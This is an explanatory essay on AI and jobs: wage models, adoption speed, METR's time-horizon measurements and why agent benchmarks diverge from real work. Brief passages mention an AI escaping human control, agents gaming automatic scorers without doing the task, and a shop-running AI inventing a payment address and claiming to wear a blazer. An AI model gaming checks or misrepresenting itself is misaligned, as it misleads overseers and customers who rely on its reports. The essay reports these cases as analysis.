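Demand sometimes does grow that much. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power was worth using for many more purposes. This Jevons effect can apply to labour too. Its strength depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If AI halves the labour that goes into a product and the price also falls by half, then with an elasticity of 1, sales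 double and employment stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales nearly triple and employment rises by 41 per cent, but with an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 29 per cent.

Automation barely changes demand for groceries. Tawil describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one attendant. Its customers will not eat more just because paying is easier, so three jobs disappear. Growing demand may also help an industry without helping its existing workers. Tawil cites the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply after mechanised looms spread. The cheaper cloth sold very well, but the jobs this created were in the mills.

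Radiologists have fared better than many people expected. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them because machines would outperform them within five years. Narayanan, in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, notes that official projections still show the profession growing for decades, although nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. For example, a hospital may also want someone who can explain a result to a surgeon and take responsibility for a mistake. If many jobs are like this, estimates of job losses based on tasks will be too high.

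Narayanan expects much of the remaining work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Lichtenberg reports that he compares work to a sandwich in which the bun, supervision, grows as the meat shrinks. This is plausible while AI makes mistakes that people can catch. Supervision is less convincing as a permanent source of jobs, because AI might take over the checking too, and firms will have a strong reason to automate it once it becomes their main expense.

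New occupations are the usual answer to that problem. Tawil reports that 60 per cent of Americans' jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, which is an average of less than 8 per cent of jobs a decade. Under the generous guess in the table, AI would make 12 per cent of labour unnecessary in a decade. At their past rate, new occupations alone would not make up for that, although old ones such as nursing can also grow.

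*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a deeper reason not to rely on new occupations. It breaks work into much smaller operations than a job description lists. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, was new, but it consists of deciding what one wants, reading the output, judging it and choosing whether to try again, all of which people did long before language models existed. On this view, a new job is a new combination of old operations, so machines that can do every operation can also do the new job as soon as someone invents it. Job creation protects workers only while machines can't do some of the operations, or while people prefer a human to do them.

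### When machines can do nearly everything

Korinek and Suh built a model of what happens to wages as those operations run out. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so extra output of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

Automation has two opposite effects on wages in this model. It puts plentiful machines to work on more tasks, which raises output and makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, so that they compete more with one another. The first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall. People lose their scarcity altogether when the automated share of tasks reaches

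*K* / (*K* + *L*)

where *K* is the amount of capital (the machines) and *L* the amount of labour. With ten times as much capital as labour, that happens when machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, or 91 per cent. In an example with strongly complementary tasks, wages climb until machines can do about 80 per cent of them. Soon afterwards they drop by about 85 per cent.

If this is even roughly right, AI could help most workers for years and then ruin their livelihoods, so good news about wages and employment today is weak evidence about later stages of automation.

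The example holds capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, and the added machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, which pushes wages back up. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Tasks that still need people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Their share shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero | Rise for ever, along with output growth of about 2% a year |
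| Baseline AGI | Disappear within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Disappear within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The speed of automation matters as well as its extent. If some tasks always remain for people, the values Korinek and Suh chose imply that faster automation raises long-run wage growth until the share of tasks left to people is shrinking by 9 per cent a year. Above that rate, faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18 per cent a year wages collapse. These thresholds are only illustrative, but both are well above the 1 per cent a year of the ordinary scenario.

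Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Slowing automation could also help workers considerably, though the loss of output would grow. A shortage of a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, would hurt workers. If the owners of that resource receive 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce.

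In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, studies the long run in an economy with AGI, which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work. Bottlenecks probably include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, while hospitality and live performance are probably supplementary. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

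People in this economy still earn wages, but the cost of replacing them sets a limit:

wage ≤ value of a unit of computing power × units needed to do the person's work

If a firm can rent computers to do an hour of bookkeeping for $4, it has no reason to pay a bookkeeper more than $4 an hour. As the economy adds computers, total income grows but this limit on wages stays the same, so workers' share of income falls towards zero. The owners of the computers receive nearly all the rest.

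Restrepo also has a more hopeful result, that total wages will be at least as high as before AGI. He reasons that workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. But the "before" in his proof is an economy with no computing power at all. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after the collapse are the same as wages with no automation. Both analyses therefore allow for a steep fall from today's wages, which depend heavily on machines. The workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help expand the supply.

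Whether workers lose income suddenly depends on what is limiting automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually as more chips become available, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but firms don't yet know how to automate some tasks, machines can take over each task as soon as someone works out how. Some workers then lose much of their income at once, while others whose tasks can't yet be automated earn a large premium.

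Both models assume that pay adjusts until everyone who wants a job has one, so a loss of demand for labour appears entirely as lower wages, not as unemployment in the ordinary sense. Unemployment follows if something such as a minimum wage stops pay from falling that far, if people would rather live on benefits or savings than work for $4 an hour, or if displaced workers lack the skills for the remaining jobs. A government could therefore prevent some unemployment by letting wages collapse, but this would reassure few people who fear mass job loss.

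### How long firms take to change

The models describe what happens once machines are doing the work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that reaching that point will take decades, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate processes that move at different speeds. In his slides, Narayanan divides the path into four stages. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. In early adoption, individuals start using the product, and in adaptation, firms, laws and habits change to suit it.

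Each stage has its own causes of delay. Turning a capable model into a dependable product takes a lot of tedious work on unusual cases (the last-mile problem). Early users have to learn what the product is good for. Adaptation may require new job descriptions, contracts and rules about who is liable for mistakes. Slow adoption also slows invention, because AI has already learned much of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Narayanan cites self-driving cars as an example of how long that can take.

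Factory electrification is the standard precedent. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity put a big motor where the engine had been and gained little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in new buildings. In the United States this happened mainly in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

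Acemoglu's July essay describes a case closer to AI. In 1997 the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking could already turn speech into text with 95 per cent accuracy. Yet consumers got little benefit from speech recognition for the next two decades, because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and software that did not work well together.

Middle managers may have their own reasons to keep employees whose reports and spreadsheets AI could produce. The political writer Richard Hanania lists eight in an essay of 9 November, which Lichtenberg summarises. For example, a manager may enjoy having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, need allies in office feuds, or feel bad about cutting jobs. Hanania concludes that human psychology and "sticky norms" limit how efficient an economy can be.

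Hanania offers no measurements, but the motives are familiar to anyone who has worked in a large office. However, a firm can act on them only while it can afford to. Lichtenberg reports an analysis by the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs, who found that automation displaces few workers while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Managers who keep unnecessary staff now may therefore only be postponing job cuts until the next recession.

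Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of American workers during the transition. The McKinsey Global Institute expects about 7 per cent to need a new occupation by 2035. Both figures include people who will soon find other work, so they fit Berger's forecast of serious disruption without lasting mass unemployment. The displacement would come closer to causing mass unemployment if most of the job cuts fell in a single recession, when few firms are hiring.

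### What could make it faster

Workers can start using AI in a browser, without the wiring and new buildings that electricity required. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports researchers' estimate that the share of American workers using generative AI in their jobs rose from 31 to 41 per cent in the year to November 2025. That is fast growth, but much of the use is light. The same researchers found that only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day, and an earlier estimate in Narayanan's slides put its share of work hours at 0.5 to 3.5 per cent.

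These figures mostly describe AI as a tool that employees use. Tawil reports that some researchers instead expect a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that could take over a remote employee's existing duties. It would receive assignments by email, use the same software as other employees and send back finished work. The firm would not have to redesign much, because its procedures already suit a worker who operates this way.

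The electricity analogy is weaker for job losses than for output. A factory that merely swapped its steam engine for a motor gained little, and a firm that merely swaps an employee for an agent might also gain little output, since a report that takes three minutes to write may still wait two days for approval. But the firm would save the employee's salary from the first month. Electricity took decades to raise productivity much, whereas an agent could displace workers without raising output at all. To do so, the agent would have to do the whole job dependably, including the parts nobody wrote down. If a person has to supervise it, it is a tool again, and job losses would follow the slower pace of task-by-task automation.

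Competition could speed up job losses even if established firms refuse to change. A new company can organise itself around AI from the start because it has no surplus managers to protect or old procedures to replace. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than others founded at the same time, have fewer layers of management, and give a smaller share of their jobs to managers and entry-level workers. Fortune (2026) reports that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson has found a small group of users who hand entire streams of work to agents. If companies built around AI can charge less, their rivals will have to cut staff or lose customers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that even a modest advantage could force competitors to follow.

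The start-up figures do not show that AI is reducing total employment. Founders who like small teams may also be the most eager to use AI, and if start-ups become cheaper, people may found more of them. *Organizing Intelligence* also points to experiments in which shops run by AI did worse over time unless people had built a lot of supporting software around them. New companies also need years to take customers from established ones, and this is likely to happen soonest in trades that are easy to enter, such as marketing or bookkeeping. Hospitals, schools and government offices employ a large share of the workforce, and start-ups cannot easily undercut them.

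## How long a task AI can complete alone, and how fast that grows

An AI system that escaped human control would have to work for weeks without help, and one that replaced a remote employee would have to finish long assignments alone. The best-known measure of how close AI is to either is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. For the best models on software tasks, it rose from about two hours in spring 2025 to roughly a working week by November 2026.

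### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking a certain type of file from a list of four, take a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing share-trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes eight hours. The professionals METR timed had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours in total on their attempts.

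METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the two and a half an ordinary average would give. When METR has no usable timings, it relies on estimates.

AI agents then attempt each of the same tasks several times, with the same instructions, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff also look for attempts in which an agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, and correct those scores.

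For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from two to four. The curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. For an 80 per cent chance, (*t* / *h*)^*β* has to equal a quarter, so

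80% horizon = *h* / 4^(1/*β*)

If *β* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.77 and 1.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, which is almost twelve doublings in about six years. In the best fit for all the leading models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95 per cent confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80 per cent horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

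METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a two-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person. People often take them to mean that the AI can work for two hours before it breaks down. When the AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person.

### The measurements so far

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The new suite gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, the same as the old suite gave once more of 2025's models were included. However, METR reused the earliest models' old results rather than retesting them. Recent progress looked much faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

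The table shows some of the horizons behind these trends, all at 50 per cent success. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
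| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because the test had few tasks that were hard enough for those models, so one more success or failure changes the estimate a lot. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

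Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, where models did worse if the work required judgement. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 110 days. The one-week figure is rounder and less certain than those in the table, since most of the human times behind it are estimates.

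### How much the doubling time matters

A doubling time of seven months leads to a very different forecast from one of three months. METR measured a horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If the best model's horizon doubles every *d* days from there, it will be 320 × 2^(365/*d*) minutes a year later. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of full-time work.

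| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | Mid-2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 54 hours | May 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

After a second year, the slowest trend would reach 70 hours and the fastest about 1,600 hours, or more than nine months of full-time work.

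Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, provided the first check on these trends. By then the slowest trend predicted a horizon of seven hours and the fastest nearly ten. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was 12 hours, above both predictions, though its uncertainty interval included them. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but raised that guess to more than 100 hours after Opus 4.6.

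The November result falls between the slowest and fastest trends. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 7.5-fold in about a year, or doubled every 126 days. Forty hours is about twice the 19 hours projected from the slowest trend and less than half the 93 hours projected from the fastest. But the uncertain starting point makes it hard to rule out either trend. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was between 170 and 729 minutes, the slowest trend gives 10 to 44 hours and the fastest gives 49 to 211. Forty hours is inside the first range and not far below the second.

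Some errors affect all models alike, so they cancel out in comparisons on the same tasks. They cancel out less when the tasks change, as they did in November. METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its January figures are not strictly comparable with later ones.

### Weaknesses in the measurements

The evidence is weakest for long tasks, which matter most for forecasts. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, and it estimated the length of the rest. One of the original method's main developers, writing for METR (2026) about its limits, passes on a colleague's concern that consistent errors in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If tasks that METR counts as 16 hours long really took eight, recent models would have shorter horizons than METR reported, while older models, which succeeded only at short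 tasks, would keep theirs. Progress would then have been slower than the chart shows.

Results also depend on which tasks METR chooses. Moving to version 1.1 of the task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. Such revisions cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Every task in the suite must also be one that a program can score, and AI companies train their models on many such tasks. METR's author thinks this makes it hard to design a suite that does not overestimate performance in real work.

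The length of a task also depends on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues tried real repairs to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours for someone new to the project, and the regular staff might do the same work in a few minutes.

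Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores people's failed attempts, even though a failure after six hours suggests that the task is long, and counting them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could change.

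The second analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), finds that multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But the best models passed through that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the speed of the more recent trends.

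The method cannot measure high reliability. With *β* at 1, the formula would give a model with a two-hour horizon a 99 per cent horizon of 73 seconds, but METR does not publish such figures. By one estimate, they would require about 300 highly varied, almost error-free tasks in each band of length. If errors made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model's 99 per cent horizon would come out as zero.

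Even the 80 per cent horizon is less informative than it looks, because METR derives it from the same two-parameter curve as the 50 per cent horizon. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the curve can flatten and lower the model's 80 per cent horizon, even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

### The capabilities index

Performance on a suite of software tasks is weak evidence about other kinds of work. Epoch AI has a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 per cent.

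The index handles this with item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Suppose models A and B have never taken the same test, but each has taken one that model C also took. Their results relative to C can be used to place A and B on one scale.

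Time horizons rest on similar statistics but measure ability in human working time, while the index has no such outside unit. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this lets the index draw on more benchmarks but makes its scores harder to interpret. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers cannot tell from these scores what work a model at 166 can do that a model at 162 cannot. The overall scores also hide differences between subjects. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167.

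Newer versions of Astra and Fable have since taken the top two places, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Anthropic and OpenAI keep internal versions of the index, and Anthropic's has been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

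Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any existing measure can settle whether AI is improving exponentially. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but no scale of AI capability has units of equal size. If four models have horizons of one, two, four and eight hours, a chart of the hours curves steeply upward, while an equally valid chart of the number of doublings (zero, one, two and three) is a straight line. This weakens any argument based only on the shape of a curve, whether the curve seems to be exploding or levelling off. It is less of a problem for a forecast that AI will complete a certain kind of task by a certain date, because people can check whether it did.

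Both measures are also biased towards work that is easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models using automatic checks. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on another test, in which models had no outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

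### What the trends imply about superintelligence

The time-horizon trend is good evidence that AI agents are quickly getting better at long software tasks. This weakens the argument that loss of control must be far off because agents cannot keep working for long. At the pace of the November update, the best models would have an even chance of completing month-long software tasks by the middle of 2027. If the 80 per cent horizon remains about five times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, an 80 per cent chance would come eight months later at that pace, or 15 months later at the original pace.

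But no time horizon, however long, amounts to superintelligence. METR measures tasks by how long they take competent professionals, so a model with a one-year horizon would succeed about half the time at tasks that take one of them a year. METR's scale can't include tasks that no person can do, because they have no human completion time.

The scale also covers too narrow a range of work. METR's author notes that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. But METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields. If horizons in a lagging field double at the same rate as in software, a hundredfold gap is a delay of only about three and a half years at the original pace and two years at the latest one. It is unknown whether they will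 keep doubling at that rate, especially in fields with no automatic way to check results.

Very long horizons are hard to define. Cotra observes that a one-hour task, such as finding the cause of a software fault, is nearly impossible to split among several people, whereas a year-long project is usually a collection of shorter tasks. AI systems that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much larger projects if some acted as managers and divided the work among the rest. AI could then do a year's work without a measured horizon of a year. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

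Forecasts beyond the measured range depend heavily on assumptions about how growth might change. One argument is that AGI could do tasks of any length that people can, so its horizon would be unlimited, and growth must therefore become faster than exponential at some point. Estimates of how much faster are largely guesswork. METR's author cites an AI Futures Project model in which changing only this assumption moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

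### What they imply about jobs

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not enable AI to automate every job with an eight-hour day. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a clear test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the resulting gap between AI's performance on these tasks and in real jobs is already very large.

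A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most employers. A METR author suggests that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not halve the human work that remains. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to sort out.

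A firm can still use an AI that fails at some tasks, however, if it can tell in advance which ones the AI will get right. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's older suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned to recognise the first third could give those tasks to the AI and the others to people. In the formula for employment, a longer horizon can therefore raise both the share of work that is exposed and the share worth automating. It does not affect how much more customers will buy when prices fall, which could decide whether anyone loses a job.

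## Why test results and real work diverge

An AI agent that can do a task may still fail at it most of the time. This reliability gap, the difference between doing a task sometimes and doing it dependably enough to be left alone with it, makes it hard for employers to know which tasks an agent will get right. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in October, OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of tasks of four to eight hours without help.

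Test results and real work diverge for three main reasons. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can check, real jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, and a mistake can cost more than the AI saves.

### What happens when AI companies delegate their own work

OpenAI's researchers use agents all day, so the company's records are some of the best evidence on how dependable AI is in a real job. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures OpenAI published in November. The company grouped delegated tasks by how long each would have taken a person and estimated how often the agent succeeded without anyone stepping in.

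| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work mattered even more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 per cent when writing the code that serves finished models to users.

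OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23 to 46 per cent does not reliably measure how much the models improved. Researchers who had learned what agents are good at would get more successes from the same model. If growing confidence led them to delegate harder work, the rise understates the models' improvement.

Judging success is also difficult. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If many of those tasks failed, the true success rates were lower than reported. But an agent that can't finish a task alone may need only a small correction. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

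An agent that needs help with half its work can still be very useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months' access to the best agents. The median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. But these are skilled people who can spot and fix bad results, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that an agent could replace them.

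According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code in October, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. AI can write most of a firm's code while completing only about one in eight changes without human help. The 88 per cent includes changes in which a person did very little, so it is a poor measure of how much labour remains.

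### Benchmarks favour work that is easy to check

Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50 per cent success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless". This is fair if several tasks build on one another, because an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing each of three successive tasks will complete all three only one time in eight.

But the judgement is too harsh for tasks whose results a program can check. If the agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time and makes four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent, and the program can pick out the attempt that worked. The agent is much less useful when only a person can tell good work from bad, because someone has to read all four attempts.

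Companies also use automatic checks to train their models. Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train for. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that by July AI could complete week-long programming tasks on MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, though not the hardest ones. OpenAI's agents were still failing most half-day tasks in October.

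Even in programming, an automatic check covers only part of what people want. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of real software repairs, counts a repair as successful if it passes the project's tests. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), maintainers of such projects rejected half of the AI repairs that passed, because the code was of poor quality or ignored the project's conventions. A score of 80 per cent on such a test might therefore mean that a maintainer would accept 40 per cent of the work.

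In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that had no automatic check. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

AI models appear to have improved at designing evaluations over the past year, but they still do not produce designs that METR wants. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider a single design useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These reports seem to conflict, but Faisal explains that reaching the bar is not the same as being usable, so the bar was presumably lower than what METR would need for its own research.

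Nobody can yet say how fast this kind of ability is growing, because METR has few tasks that test it and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" cannot be converted into a doubling time. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", although one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

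### Jobs depend on things nobody wrote down

METR's tasks are self-contained, but an office job involves a lot of information that nobody has written down. An assistant booking a meeting may know that two of the guests no longer speak to each other, that the director dislikes early flights, and that each client means something different by "urgent". A new employee learns these things by watching people and making small mistakes, but an agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones has to be told them.

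METR acknowledged this limit when it introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It observed that AI could not reliably handle even relatively low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance, and said the link between rapidly rising capabilities and real-world effects was unclear.

Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an early experiment at Anthropic in which an AI ran an entire business, a small shop for the company's employees. The AI invented an address for receiving payments, so some of the money could not reach it. When customers asked for tungsten cubes, it started selling metal objects without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper would know to check the cost of stock before pricing it, so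 few people would think to put that in the instructions.

Researchers call this pattern "jagged", meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and hopeless at another that seems no harder to a person. This makes an agent hard to manage, because people normally predict how well a colleague will do a task from how well they did similar ones.

A trial METR ran in 2025 is the best-known evidence that unwritten context matters. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

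These developers already knew their code well, so the AI could tell them little that was new, and its work often fell short of their high standards. But the trial tested models from early 2025, and its result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models appeared to make developers materially faster.

METR no longer trusts this kind of trial to measure how much AI speeds up developers. Some developers refused to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. If AI halves the time needed for four tasks out of ten and makes no difference to the other six, a trial will show no speed-up for a developer who holds back those four. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is no longer a good measure of how much they get done. METR thinks the true speed-up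 was probably larger than its data indicated.

The developers in the 2025 trial mistakenly believed that AI had helped them, which may be the trial's most useful finding that still holds. Their mistake is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask workers how much AI helps, including the one at OpenAI.

### When checking costs more than doing

Whether an unreliable agent saves time depends on how long it takes someone to find its mistakes. Take a market report that an analyst can write in an hour. With an agent, the analyst has to give instructions, check the result and write the report anyway if the agent has got it wrong. The expected time in minutes is

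instructions + checking + (1 − *p*) × 60

where *p* is the agent's chance of success. The table assumes that giving instructions takes five minutes.

| How the analyst checks | Checking time | Agent's success rate | Expected total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an automatic test | 2 minutes | 50% | 37 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Reads it closely | 30 minutes | 50% | 65 minutes | −5 minutes |
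| Reads it closely | 30 minutes | 80% | 47 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Repeats the research | 55 minutes | 95% | 63 minutes | −3 minutes |

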